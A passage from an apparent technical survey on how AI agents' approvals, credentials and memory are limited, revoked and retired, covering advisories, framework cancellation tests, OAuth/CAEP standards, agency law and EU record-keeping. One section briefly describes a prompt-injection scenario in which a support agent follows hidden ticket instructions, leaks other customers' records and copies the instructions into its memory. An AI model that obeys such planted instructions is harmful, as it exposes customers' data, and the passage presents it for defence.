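This is a good objection to relying only on the end of a task. It applies less to the smaller jobs such an agent does, like answering one email or booking one appointment, because those do end. The standing instruction and the memory that accumulates around it remain open, and there are three main ways to limit them.

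**Periodic renewal** makes the standing permission lapse unless someone extends it. A user might renew the inbox assistant's access every month, after seeing how the assistant had used it. It matters who renews the permission. Ding and colleagues describe credentials for helper agents that expire within a fixed time after the parent agent stops sending signals. Those would stop helpers whose parent has stopped, but a parent that runs normally would keep its helpers running long after the user had lost interest.

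A time limit also allows a fast agent to do more than a slow one, so another design in the survey limits the number of operations. With a limit of 50, an agent that hasn't learned its permission was withdrawn can perform at most 50 more operations, whether they take a minute or a week.

**Each item can have its own expiry date**, since memories go out of date at different rates. The exception for packages could expire with the library update, while the note about dates could last until the library's next version. AOEP-v0 has a field for such a limit. A summary needs the earliest expiry date among its sources, or combining the exception with the note would make the exception last longer. Some memory systems instead rank items lower in search results as they age, but that isn't enough for a permission, because the right query can still find it.

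An expired exception can remain on record as evidence of what the user once allowed, provided that the agent can no longer act on it.

**Fresh consent** means the agent asks the user before relying on old state to authorise a new action. Permission epochs can limit how often it has to ask. Suppose the agent saved a note of the exception for packages during epoch 3, and the user later withdrew the exception, which started epoch 4. When the agent finds the note, the epoch numbers don't match, so it has to ask. If nothing had changed, it could proceed with low-risk actions and ask only about serious ones. The check should happen at the commit point, as with any other approval.

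Consent works poorly if people don't know what the agent has stored. In an audit of 2,050 ChatGPT memory entries that Ding and colleagues cite, the system had created 96% without the user asking it to. A useful consent request would therefore show the stored item, its source and the action the item would be used to authorise. The user's answer should cover only that action, because saving a "yes" as a general preference would create another permission with no end.

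All three measures require effort from users or developers, and they would be excessive for a note that can't affect anything important. AOEP-v0 tests whether a system keeps some of the necessary records, but not whether people would still read renewal requests after a year of receiving them.

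## Evidence from deployed agents

Researchers mostly test agent permissions on services they have built or configured themselves. Software companies usually learn about failures from people who report them, then publish a security advisory that describes the flaw and names the version that fixes it. These advisories are useful evidence because they concern products that people were already using.

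### Seventeen fixed flaws

Santos-Grueiro collected seventeen advisories in which an approval failed to limit what an agent did. Thirteen concern OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent. Two concern Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and two concern Claude Code.

He set his selection rule before he read them. The company's advisory, or the flaw's entry in the public CVE catalogue, had to name a fixed version, an approval or policy, and a lasting effect that went beyond that approval or policy. He excluded mistakes in parsing commands, forged approvals, approvals an agent gave itself, and actions that ran without any approval. He also excluded four advisories whose meaning was open to dispute.

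In twelve of the seventeen, the product ran something the approval had never covered, even if nothing changed between the approval and the action. Cursor, for example, showed users a command to approve but hid its arguments, the extra words that determine what the command does. OpenClaw displayed one command for approval and ran a different program.

In the other five, the product acted on an approval after a change that should have ended it. Someone had rewritten a script, edited a configuration entry, redirected a folder link, changed where the computer looks for programs, or tightened a policy.

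In one OpenClaw case, a user approved a command that runs whatever instructions the file script.sh contains, and someone then changed the file. The command still matched the approved text exactly, so OpenClaw ran it with the new contents. Version 2026.3.8 compares the script with a snapshot taken at approval.

One of the Claude Code flaws needed no such change. The approval covered a plugin at one commit, a saved version of its code identified by a hash. Claude Code instead used the newest code on a branch with the same name. Version 2.1.179 checks that the code matches the approved hash.

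A shorter approval would have stopped the rewritten script only if it had expired before the rewrite. It would not have helped with the plugin, because the wrong code could run immediately.

At least three of the twelve involved approvals that OpenClaw had stored for reuse. One let an approved program run with different arguments, one carried over to another folder, and one carried over to another machine. An overly broad approval does more damage when it is stored, because every later session that relies on it gets the same extra access. In all three cases, the fix Santos-Grueiro lists ties the approval more closely to what the user agreed to but doesn't make it expire sooner.

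Only one of the seventeen resembles a withdrawn approval. OpenClaw ran a queued action after the operator had tightened the policy that allowed it. The fixed version checks the policy when it delivers the action to the machine that will carry it out. The action runs later, so the check could still miss a policy change made in between. Commit-time authorization would require the check when the action runs. Santos-Grueiro also cites a clearer case from ordinary software. In 2024, the makers of Jenkins, a server that builds and tests programs automatically, disclosed that one of its plugins let people rerun a script that was no longer approved.

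The advisories can't show how often approvals fail. OpenClaw's large share may reflect how many flaws its developers publish as well as how many it has, and the selection rule leaves out unfixed flaws. An advisory also describes what a product could do, whether or not anyone was harmed. The choice of cases seems reasonably sound, since an AI agent that separately applied the rule agreed with 18 of 21 decisions about which advisories to include.

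### How tools connect an approval to an action

Many of these flaws result from what a product records when a user gives approval. Santos-Grueiro compared five tools, including OpenHands (an open platform for coding agents) and the OpenAI Agents SDK (a toolkit for building agents).

| Tool | How it applies an approval |
|---|---|
| LangChain 1.4.4 | Matches approvals to waiting actions by their order, without rechecking policy or outside facts |
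| OpenHands SDK 1.47.0 | Runs every waiting action after one confirmation, without rechecking policy or outside facts |
| OpenAI Agents SDK 0.23.1 | Looks up a decision tied to the request's identifier and a fingerprint of its inputs |
| Claude Code | Checks again where a file's path leads when it opens the file |
| Codex | OpenAI's documentation doesn't specify what a one-time approval is tied to |

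The fingerprint in OpenAI's toolkit would show that a request's inputs had changed since the approval. If the inputs only name a script, though, the fingerprint wouldn't detect a change to the script's contents, which was the problem in OpenClaw.

Matching a reviewer's answers to an agent's requests by order is fragile. Suppose an agent asks to read a report and delete a folder, and the reviewer allows only the reading. If the approval screen returns the two answers in the wrong order, the agent gets permission to delete the folder. Matching by order is still the default, according to LangChain's current developer guide, *Human in the loop*. Version 1.4.6 added a mode in which each request has its own identifier, which the reviewer's answer must include. LangChain recommends this mode for new agents and plans to make it the default in the next major release.

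An identifier shows which request the reviewer answered, but not how long the request remains reasonable. In the newer mode, an unanswered request stays open, and the tool runs whenever an approval arrives. In the library update, the agent might propose a merge on Monday and the user might approve it on Wednesday, after the code has changed.

Santos-Grueiro tested LangChain in 23 runs across five models, changing the approval or a fact behind it after the agent had made its request. LangChain applied all 28 resulting writes, although none still had valid authority. When he added his own checks, the system refused all 28. The test shows that LangChain doesn't check whether authority is still valid before a write, but he arranged every change himself, so it doesn't measure how often such changes occur in ordinary use.

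An agent's action can go ahead even after a reviewer rejects it. LangChain lets developers set a condition for which requests need review, such as any payment above a certain amount. It checks the condition again after the reviewer answers. If the result has changed to "no review needed", the tool runs even if the reviewer rejected the request. LangChain therefore tells developers to write conditions that always give the same result for the same request.

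The newer mode can also repeat an action. If a reviewer sends several answers together and one is invalid, the tools for the other answers may run while their requests still appear to be waiting. If the reviewer answers those requests again, the tools run twice.

### Work that continues after a stop command

A user who sees an agent doing something wrong will probably try to cancel it. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) measured whether cancellation prevents further effects. He is an independent researcher, and his preprint also proposes his own tool as a remedy.

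Khan wrote small test programs for six agent frameworks. The programs used no language model, so the results depend only on the frameworks. Each program started an action, then cancelled the run or let a time limit pass, and recorded whether the action still took effect. Every result was the same in at least three computing environments.

The results depended largely on the kind of tool. A blocking tool runs on a separate thread, which the framework can't interrupt once it has started. An asynchronous tool regularly returns control to the framework, giving it a chance to stop the tool. In the table, "late effect" means the action took effect after the framework reported the cancellation or timeout. A dash means the test didn't apply or Khan didn't run it.

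| Framework | Cancelled during a blocking tool | Cancelled during an asynchronous tool | Time limit passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Late effect | Stopped | Late effect |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Late effect | — | Stopped |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Late effect | Stopped | Late effect |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Late effect | Stopped | Stopped, or refused to set the limit |
| CrewAI | Late effect | — | Reported the timeout only after the effect |
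| LangGraph.js | — | Late effect | Late effect |

LangGraph and Microsoft's framework had no time limit of their own for a whole run, so Khan used one set by the surrounding program.

The late effects occur because cancellation makes the program stop waiting for the agent, but the tool's thread keeps running. In the library update, the user might cancel while the agent is publishing a package, see "cancelled" on the screen and find the package online a few seconds later.

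Khan ranks this as less serious than a failed approval because only the action already in progress gets through. That is reasonable if the action is an email or a file edit, but it might instead create a scheduled job or a new token, which could stay active for months after the user cancelled the run.

The differences between frameworks suggest that developers can avoid much of the problem. OpenAI's toolkit rejects a time limit on a tool it can't interrupt, so the developer finds out that the limit wouldn't work. Khan also tested Temporal, a system for running long jobs reliably. A tool that regularly reported its progress to Temporal received the cancellation and stopped, while the same tool without those reports finished its work. Temporal documents this behaviour. A developer who wants a dependable stop therefore has to write each tool to report its progress and stop when cancelled.

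These results support the choice in Zhu and Wang's protocol for root-scoped quiescence not to accept a cancellation message as proof.

### Actions that run while the user decides

Approval steps can have a similar gap, because an agent may start several actions at once and a pause for approval may stop only one of them. In the library update, the agent might ask for permission to merge the branch and, in the same step, announce the new version to customers. If the user then refuses the merge, the announcement will already have gone out.

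Khan found this in all five frameworks that let a person approve an action in advance. He didn't count CrewAI, which asks for review only after a tool has run. He then generated 1,000 random workflows in LangGraph to find out which actions were affected. All 577 actions that shared a step with the approval request ran during the pause, while none of the 694 actions scheduled for later steps did.

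To test whether real models trigger the problem, Khan gave four of them three tasks that had triggered it in earlier tests. In each run, the model could request a sensitive action, such as a deletion, together with a harmless lookup. The models did so in 215 of 1,200 runs, and all 215 sensitive actions took effect during the pause for review. The count ranged from none of 300 runs for a DeepSeek model to 133 of 300 for GPT-4o, a 2024 model. When Khan routed the actions through his own tool, SoundGate, which holds each one until the reviewer decides, none took effect during the pause.

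These figures depend partly on how he built the workflow, because he put the sensitive action on a branch beside the approval request. In the random workflows, LangGraph held back every action that came after the request, so a developer could prevent the failure by placing each sensitive action after its own approval request.

The problem also seems less common in ordinary work. On customer-service tasks from τ-bench, which Khan did not write, two models produced 71 sets of requests that included a sensitive action, and none of those sets also contained a harmless lookup. But GPT-4o requested two sensitive changes together in 9 of its 52 sets, and refusing one would not necessarily have stopped the other.

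Khan wrote in July that he had found no framework documentation warning that neighbouring actions go ahead during a pause. LangChain now gives an example in which a model requests three tools at once, and the one that needs no review runs immediately while the other two wait. This is harmless because the tool only reads data, but a developer who exempts a tool that sends messages should expect it to run immediately too.

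### Problems that users reported

Khan also searched the frameworks' public issue trackers, where users describe faults. He counted thirteen reports from people outside his project:

- six of actions that ran again after a pause
- five of approval requests that interfered with one another when several were open
- two of work that survived a cancellation

One of the cancellation reports came from a LlamaIndex user whose program kept executing until it finished, even though its run had already stopped or timed out. The same thing happened in Khan's own test.

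The actions are repeated because LangGraph, when it resumes after an approval, runs the paused step again from the beginning, so anything the agent did earlier in that step happens twice. LlamaIndex, Microsoft's framework and OpenAI's toolkit keep a record of completed work and didn't repeat it in the tests. A one-use grant would also help, because the service would refuse the second attempt.

No user reported that an action had run while they were deciding whether to approve another. Users might never notice this failure, as Khan suggests, but his evidence for it comes only from his own experiments. The reports do establish that repeated actions and failed cancellations reach users. They can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because nobody knows how many runs went well. Most of the reports concern LangGraph, which has the largest issue tracker.

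### Session limits and temporary credentials

Some companies limit an agent's access for each session. Snowflake, which hosts business databases, sells a control called Restricted Session Scopes that caps access whenever an agent is working. The cap can only reduce the permissions the user already has. In Snowflake's example, agents may read data throughout the company's account but write only to one sandbox database, and they can't use the role that reveals personal details.

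In Snowflake's coding agent, an administrator can set the maximum permissions for every agent session in the company or for one person's agents. Users can add a stricter limit to a single session. That limit ends with the session, so a user who forgets to set it again gives the next session everything the administrator allows.

The control applies only to sessions that Snowflake recognises as an agent's, including those of its own agents and of outside agents that identify themselves. An outside agent that used a person's ordinary login without identifying itself would presumably get that person's full access.

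Ending a session doesn't remove what the agent built. The sandbox rule should still make cleanup easier, because any leftover tables will be in one known database. Snowflake reports that customers who tried the feature early used it for this kind of sandbox, or began with read-only access and widened it later. It gives no figures on mistakes prevented or work blocked.

Amazon's cloud company, AWS, advises customers in *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries* to give agents credentials that expire after 15 to 60 minutes. Any unusual access an operation needs should end automatically when the operation is complete or the session expires. AWS also recommends a review every three months to remove permissions that agents no longer use. It warns against widening an agent's permissions after every access error and never narrowing them again.

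The review matters because each new credential is based on the agent's role, which is its standing set of permissions. If an agent stops needing access to a customer database the day after a review, its new credentials could still include that access for almost three months unless someone restricts them individually.

AWS suggests using activity logs to find unused permissions. That works well for routine jobs, but a permission for a yearly task or an emergency repair would also look unused, so someone who knows the work should check the list before removing anything. All this is advice from AWS and doesn't show how many companies follow it.

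### How long coding agents keep an approval

In Claude Code, how long an approval lasts depends on what the user approved. Permission to edit files without asking ends with the session. According to Anthropic's current documentation, if the user picks "don't ask again" for a shell command, Claude Code saves a permanent rule that applies to later sessions anywhere in the same repository. Anthropic previously described such a rule as permanent for one command in one project directory.

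The longer-lasting approval can be the more powerful one, because a shell command can do much more than edit a file. The rule also matches the text of the command, so if the user in the library update saved an approval for the test command on Monday, Claude Code could run the tests in a later session without asking, even if someone had rewritten them. This resembles the flaw in OpenClaw, except that here the rule works as Anthropic intended. Anthropic recommends a sandbox for protection that doesn't depend on a command's wording.

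Claude Code offers to save a rule only when it can show the user everything the rule would allow. For some commands, it offers only a one-time approval. This should prevent the kind of mistake that Cursor's hidden arguments caused, if the user reads the prompt.

Users can remove a saved rule in a settings dialog, and the change applies from the agent's next tool call. Before version 2.1.234, the dialog didn't open until the agent had finished its current turn, so a user who noticed a dangerous rule mid-turn had to interrupt the agent or wait.

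### Repair after an agent has finished

*When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) examines how well public documents explain what happens before and after an agent acts. It covers 46 research papers and 17 other sources, such as technical documentation and governance frameworks. The table gives part of the paper's count.

| What a reader could find out | Clearly described | Partly described |
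|---|---|---|
| Which tools the agent can use | 40 of 63 | 15 of 63 |
| What records it leaves of its actions | 37 of 63 | 23 of 63 |
| Where a check comes before a serious action | 6 of 63 | 40 of 63 |
| How to reverse or repair an effect | 2 of 63 | 38 of 63 |
| How an affected person can challenge an action | 1 of 63 | 28 of 63 |

A source counted as clearly describing recovery only if it explained how someone could undo, compensate for or otherwise correct an effect outside the agent. Retrying the task didn't count. Many of the partial cases were snapshots that could restore files but couldn't recall a message or undo a later release. Both clear cases were research papers, so none of the 17 sources that weren't research papers met the standard.

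These figures cover only what the sources explain, and the products may have undocumented controls. Many of the papers were about agents' abilities, where repair was unlikely to come up. Shi and DiFranzo chose the sources deliberately, and one person did the main coding without an independent check. A different sample might well contain more than two clear descriptions of repair. Still, the gap between those two and the 40 clear descriptions of tools is large enough that a company comparing agents should expect to ask suppliers directly about repair.

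Repair is hardest when an attacker has used the agent to leave something behind. In Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents*, Vinay Thakker, technology chief at KloudStax, imagines a customer-support agent that reads a ticket with hidden instructions and leaks other customers' records over the following week. The company finds the ticket and ends the session. But the agent may already have copied the instructions into its memory, a shared settings file or a reply template, in which case it would follow them again in the next session. Thakker advises cleaning everything the agent could write to, as well as revoking its credentials.

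That advice also gives companies a reason to restrict write access before anything goes wrong. An investigator would have two places to search if an agent could change only one branch and its own memory, but if the agent could write to every shared folder, the search might take weeks and still miss something.

Thakker also describes the most expensive agent incident he has seen this year. Agents on one engineer's account spent about $500,000 on cloud infrastructure in roughly 36 hours, and the spending was eventually discovered from the bill. He doesn't name the company, so the story is hard to check, and he doesn't say how long the clean-up took.

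If the spending was steady, it came to nearly $14,000 an hour. Thakker's proposed rules for coding agents include a cap on spending or running time that ends the session. At that rate, a $5,000 cap would have stopped these agents after about 22 minutes, if it counted cloud charges as they arose. Ending the session would not necessarily have shut down the machines the agents had already rented.

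## Standards and law on retiring agents and keeping their records

A company that retires an agent has to notify every service that gave the agent access, decide what happens to the things it made, and keep enough records to answer questions later. Technical standards cover the notices fairly well, but companies don't have to follow those standards unless a contract or a regulator requires it. The law on authority and records is binding, but lawmakers and judges wrote most of it with people and companies in mind.

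### How a service learns that access has ended

*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (RFC 7009; Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) sets out the basic method, in which a program that no longer needs a token asks the server that issued it to cancel it. Under the standard, the server must be able to cancel refresh tokens and should be able to cancel access tokens. A server can therefore comply by cancelling the refresh token but leaving the current access token working until it expires.

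The request to cancel a token has to come from the program that received the token. A crashed agent won't send one, and a working agent can't cancel a token that the server issued to a different program. In the library update, the agent couldn't cancel the nightly job's token if the server had issued it to the scheduler. The user would have to withdraw that permission separately.

The server sends the same success code whether it has just cancelled a token or never recognised it, since the token doesn't work in either case. If a clean-up script sends the wrong token, it gets a success code while the token that should have been cancelled stays live.

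How quickly a cancellation takes effect depends on the kind of token. The service checks a reference token with the issuer at each request, so a cancellation takes effect almost at once. A self-contained token carries its own permissions, so the service can check it without contacting the issuer. If the agent's five-day token in the library update is self-contained and is cancelled on Wednesday at 5 p.m., it will still work until it expires on Saturday morning unless someone notifies the service.

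Lodderstedt and colleagues suggest short-lived access tokens as an alternative. A ten-minute token stops working within ten minutes even if no message gets through, as long as the issuer doesn't renew it. But a fast agent can do a lot in ten minutes. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, an industry standards body, describes an advertising agent that turns one instruction into hundreds of requests within seconds. South would therefore limit the number of operations as well as the time, as one design in Ding and colleagues' survey does.

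A service can also receive a notice. Cappalli and Tulshibagwale (2025), in *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0*, define standard messages that one system can send another when something about a user or session changes, so that the receiver can reduce access. The profile, usually called CAEP, covers "robotic" users as well as human ones. A companion standard, the Shared Signals Framework, handles delivery. The OpenID Foundation approved both in September 2025, after more than six years of work according to Tulshibagwale (2025), in *SGNL welcomes the publication of the final Shared Signals and CAEP specifications!*

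A notice ends access only if the service acts on it. The OpenID Foundation's *CAEP Interoperability Profile* (draft, July 2026) sets minimum features for three kinds of message, which report a revoked session, a changed credential, or a change in whether a device meets security rules. A service need not support all three, so a company should ask which ones its suppliers act on before relying on them.

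### One withdrawal, from the issuer to the service

Suppose the user withdraws the agent's access on Wednesday at 5 p.m., and the company hosting the code uses CAEP. The times below are illustrative.

| Time | What happens | What the delay depends on |
|---|---|---|
| 5:00 p.m. | The issuer records the withdrawal and cancels the refresh token | Nothing |
| 5:01 p.m. | The issuer puts a signed notice in its outgoing queue | The issuer's workload |
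| 5:05 p.m. | The code host collects and stores the notice | How often it checks for notices |
| 5:06 p.m. | The code host informs its own servers | Its internal network |
| 5:08 p.m. | The last server discards its saved copy of the permission | How long servers keep saved answers |
| Saturday, 9 a.m. | The token expires | The lifetime someone chose on Monday |

With the notice, the agent can keep changing code for up to eight minutes, compared with 64 hours without it. The issuer could shorten that by a few minutes by pushing the notice to the code host instead of waiting for the host to check. Keycloak, the login system that Liu and colleagues tested, supports both methods.

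If the step at 5:06 fails, the issuer has no reason to send the notice again, because the code host has already acknowledged it. Liu and colleagues produced this fault deliberately, and they note that no protocol can inform a server it can't reach. The code host could set its servers to refuse every request when they haven't received a recent message from it, but a network fault would then stop legitimate work too. A shorter expiry is a simpler precaution, and a one-hour token would cut the worst case in this example from 64 hours to one.

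### Drafts on revocation and delegation

A security team that discovers a compromised account may not know which programs hold tokens for it. Parecki (2026), in *Global Token Revocation*, proposes a single request that covers them all. The team sends the server the user's identifier, and the server must then cancel all of that user's refresh tokens and require a new sign-in before it issues more. The server should also cancel access tokens, but the draft doesn't require this because some servers can't.

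The server's success reply means only that it has started. Parecki added an optional CAEP notice for when it has finished, but that notice covers only the issuer's own work. Liu and colleagues point out that it doesn't require confirmation from the places where an agent uses its tokens.

Using the proposal to stop an agent that works under its user's login would also sign the user out of everything. If each agent had its own account, a company could stop the agent without signing out the user.

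Two other proposals concern delegation. One, *OAuth for AI Agents on Behalf of Users*, would identify both the user and the agent in the token, so that a service could distinguish a person's request from one an agent makes for them. The other, AIMS, combines existing standards into a design for agent identity, including how to manage an agent from creation to retirement. In *AI Identity*, Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) found that key parts of AIMS on security were still unwritten.

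The table gives the status of these documents. Publication as a standard doesn't make any of them compulsory.

| Document | Status |
|---|---|
| Token revocation, by Lodderstedt and colleagues | Voluntary; on the internet standards track since 2013 |
| Shared Signals Framework and CAEP | Voluntary; final since September 2025 |
| CAEP interoperability profile | Proposed; draft of July 2026 |
| Global token revocation, by Parecki | Proposed; individual draft of February 2026, with an expiry date of 29 August 2026 |
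| Token Status List, a way to publish which tokens are invalid | Proposed; still a draft when Parecki cited it in February 2026 |
| Watson's draft on refresh-token expiry | Proposed; under revision by a working group |
| AIMS | Proposed; individual draft as of April 2026 |
| OAuth for agents acting on behalf of users | Proposed as of October 2025 |

Anyone can submit an internet draft, and it lapses after six months unless its author posts a new version. An individual draft is therefore evidence of a proposal, not of industry agreement.

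None of these proposals solves revocation for every kind of token. Some token formats let an agent give a helper a copy with narrower permissions without contacting the issuer. South calls revocation in chains of such copies largely unsolved, because the issuer may not know the copies exist.

Official guidance from the United States is at an early stage. According to Otsuka and colleagues, the cybersecurity centre of NIST, the national standards agency, has published a concept paper with five areas of focus but no instructions for putting them into practice. A separate federal initiative on agent standards began in February 2026. In their April survey, Otsuka and colleagues concluded that companies couldn't derive specific controls from the concept paper, including how long an agent's credential should last. AWS's recommendation of 15 to 60 minutes is more specific, but it is one supplier's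 advice.

### Removing an agent's identity

Revoking an agent's access stops it from using its current credentials. The agent's account may still exist, other companies may still trust it, and it may still have permission to open certain files. Anyone who can issue a new credential for that account can restore all of this access. South therefore distinguishes revocation from de-provisioning, which removes the identity and everything attached to it.

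He describes offboarding in a company as follows:

1. An event such as a security alert or the end of the agent's useful life starts the process.
2. The company deletes the agent's identity from its central login system, which also invalidates the agent's credentials.
3. The login system notifies every connected service, for example through the Shared Signals Framework.
4. Each service removes the agent from its access lists.
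5. The company transfers the things the agent owned to someone else or shuts them down.

Many companies already automate the second step for employees with SCIM, a standard for creating, updating and deleting accounts across services. When someone leaves, the personnel system can trigger the deletion of their accounts. An experimental extension would give agents their own type of SCIM record, with named owners and group memberships. The process South describes is voluntary guidance and depends on services accepting such records.

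It would be safer to arrange the transfer of what an agent leaves behind before deleting its identity. Some systems delete whatever belongs to a deleted account, as Kubernetes does by default with an owner's dependents, and others leave it with no owner. In the library update, the company should first suspend the agent so it can't create anything else, then decide what happens to each leftover item, and then delete the identity.

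South also advises companies not to tie an agent's management to a single user's workflow. If the agent belonged to the user who set up the library update, and that user left, the job might keep running without anyone noticing.

Old records must remain understandable after a company deletes an agent's identity. A log entry for a file change by agent 4172 is useful only if someone can still find out what agent 4172 was. The company should remove the agent's identifier from access lists, keep it in the logs with a short description of the agent, and never give it to another agent.

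Many companies couldn't follow these steps yet because their agents have no separate identity to remove. Otsuka and colleagues cite figures showing that 21.9% of organisations treat agents as separate identities, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys. Cutting off one agent that uses a shared key means replacing the key for every other agent that uses it.

### What remains after an AI system is withdrawn

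Frimpong's *AI Debris* (2026) looks at what an AI system leaves in an organisation rather than in its computers. For example, a bank might switch off a system that scores loan applicants, but its scores stay in customer records and staff keep applying its cut-offs out of habit. Frimpong sorts these remnants into six kinds, concerning trust, responsibility, staff skills, data, procedures and unrepaired harm to particular people.

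His decommissioning protocol has 13 steps, numbered 0 to 12. Each step specifies the evidence an auditor should be able to find.

| Steps | What the organisation does | Examples of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | Records the decision to withdraw the system, preserves its outputs and documents what people used it for | Signed authorisation, decision logs, list of user roles |
| 3–7 | Looks for incidents, contaminated data, leftover routines, lost skills, mistrust and exclusion | Incident register, data history, comparison of procedures before and after |
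| 8–9 | Lets affected people challenge past decisions and names someone responsible for the remaining risk | Appeals channel, named officer |
| 10–12 | Makes repairs, explains them and records the lessons | Register of corrections, public notice, review |

Frimpong proposes the protocol but reports no test of it. He uses two cases to illustrate the problem. Amazon abandoned a recruiting tool that had learned to favour men, but he found no independent account of how it affected later hiring, and says that any lasting influence is an inference. The evidence is much better for the second case, in which the Dutch tax authority used an algorithm to flag childcare benefit claims. A parliamentary inquiry concluded that officials had wrongly accused about 26,000 families of fraud. The government resigned in January 2021, long after the authority had stopped using the algorithm, and later that year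 fewer than half of the recognised victims had received compensation.

Frimpong himself objects that an organisation following the protocol would produce the evidence most likely to be used against it. He doubts that many would follow it voluntarily. He expects it to work only if regulators or large customers require it and the law gives some protection to organisations that report their failures honestly, as it does for incident reports in aviation.

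The protocol is for whole systems that affect many people, and it would be excessive for an agent that updated one library. Step 9, which names someone responsible for the remaining risk, is still useful at that scale. South's offboarding gives each leftover item an owner, but it doesn't necessarily make anyone responsible for harm discovered later, such as a fault in a package the agent installed.

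### Acts done before and after authority ends

Withdrawing an agent's authority doesn't always end the user's legal responsibility for what it does next. In common-law countries such as England, Australia and the United States, the person an agent acts for is called the principal. The agent has actual authority if the principal gave it permission, in words or by implication. It has ostensible authority if the principal's words or conduct led a third party to reasonably believe that it had permission.

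Suppose a company's purchasing agent regularly orders machines from a cloud supplier, and the company withdraws the agent's authority at noon. An order placed at 11:50 remains binding, because withdrawal doesn't undo what the agent did while it had authority. The agent has no actual authority to place an order at 12:10, but the company may still have to pay for it if the supplier hadn't heard about the withdrawal and relied in good faith on their earlier dealings.

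*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites Drew v Nunn, an English case from 1879. A man had let a trader believe that his wife could buy goods on his credit. He became insane, which ended her actual authority, but the trader didn't know and kept supplying her. The court held the husband liable. The supplier in the example would make a similar argument about the order at 12:10.

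These rules bind human agents and companies, but it's uncertain how far they apply to software because an AI agent isn't a legal person. In Moffatt v Air Canada, a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements, and held the airline responsible. The decision makes it risky for a company to blame its agent, but it doesn't settle when an agent's order creates a contract. Blycha and colleagues quote a registration statement in which Anthropic tells prospective investors that this is unclear.

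A company that withdraws an agent's authority should therefore cancel its tokens and also notify the businesses the agent dealt with. Cancelling a token stops the order at 12:10 only if the supplier's system checks the token. If the agent can place orders by email, the company needs to tell the supplier that the agent's authority has ended.

### AULA, a proposal to carry legal notice by machine

Blycha and colleagues propose the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA) to shorten the time during which a third party can rely on an agent's authority after it has ended. A public registry would link each agent to a legally responsible person or company. Contracts would set the agent's authority in clauses that software can apply, and a checkpoint on each side of a deal would test every act against those clauses.

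When a company withdraws an agent's authority, AULA would invalidate the agent's credential and every credential derived from it, including those of helper agents. It would notify other parties' checkpoints of the withdrawal, then record it in the registry. A supplier whose checkpoint hadn't received the notice could still accept the agent's credential until it expired. If credentials lasted ten minutes, suppliers that checked them could keep accepting the agent for at most about ten minutes after the withdrawal.

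The company and the supplier could agree in their contract that a withdrawal sent this way counts as legal notice, and specify who pays for orders placed in the gap. A supplier that ignored a failed check would struggle to argue that it had reasonably relied on the agent. AULA would also record separately when the authority legally ended and when the agent stopped, which would help a court decide on the order at 12:10.

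Contracts bind only the parties that sign them. Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that a registry entry could not count as notice to anyone else without new legislation. They also leave open whether a credential could create ostensible authority. If it could, an uncancelled credential would be a legal risk as well as a technical one, because the company would in effect still be presenting the agent as authorized.

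AULA is a proposal. Its authors had simulations under way when they published the paper, but reported no results.

### Records that must stay and data that must go

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically. Providers, which supply the systems, and deployers, which use them, must keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law sets a different period. These duties are binding law but don't apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had moved the start dates to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices.

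An agent that screens job applicants would count as high-risk, but one that updates a software library normally would not, so its user could choose how long to keep the log.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is already binding and applies to any agent that handles personal data covered by the regulation. Organisations must collect no more personal data than they need and keep it in identifiable form no longer than necessary. People can ask an organisation to erase their data, for example when it is no longer needed, but the organisation may keep any data it needs to meet a legal duty or deal with a legal claim.

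Agent logs contain more personal data than one might expect. South wants each entry to name both the agent and the person it acted for, so that an investigator can tell them apart. This also makes the log a record of what that person did all day at work. South acknowledges the conflict between privacy and accountability and suggests cryptographic methods that prove an agent had permission without revealing its identity. Fitting these methods into existing standards remains difficult.

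Suppose a company's recruitment agent assesses a woman's application on 1 March 2028. The company hires someone else in April and retires the agent on 30 April. On 1 May, the woman asks the company to erase her data. The company must keep the log entry for her assessment until at least 1 September, counting six months from the date of the entry.

The two laws partly defer to each other. The AI Act allows data-protection law to change the six-month minimum, and the GDPR allows an organisation to keep what another law requires. Neither says exactly which words in this log must stay. For most systems, the AI Act describes what the log is for, such as identifying risks and monitoring how the system works, and doesn't list every item it must contain. A reasonable approach is to consider each part separately:

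| What the company holds | What it could do on 1 May | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Time of the assessment, agent's identifier and software version | Keep until at least 1 September | The log needs them to show what the system did |
| Applicant's reference number and score | Keep until at least 1 September, with her name stored separately | The company may need to trace and explain the result |
| Full copy of her CV in the log | Erase, unless the company can show why the log needs it | A reference to the CV may be enough |
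| CV and notes in the agent's memory | Erase, along with summaries and other copies | The job is filled and the agent no longer needs them |
| Everything relevant to a discrimination claim | Keep while the claim is open or realistically expected | The GDPR has an exception for legal claims |

Replacing a person's name with a number in a record reduces the risk, but the record isn't anonymous while the company can still match the number to the person. The GDPR still applies, so the company needs a deadline for deleting the record as well as a minimum period for keeping it.

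Erasing the CV is much easier if the company stored it outside the log from the start, as with the contents of an agent's memory.

Retiring the agent on 30 April doesn't shorten the period for keeping the log. If the company stores the log under the agent's account and deletes that account during offboarding, it loses a record the law requires. Before deleting the account, the company should move the log to one with a human owner, who can answer the applicant's request and delete the entry when it is due for deletion.
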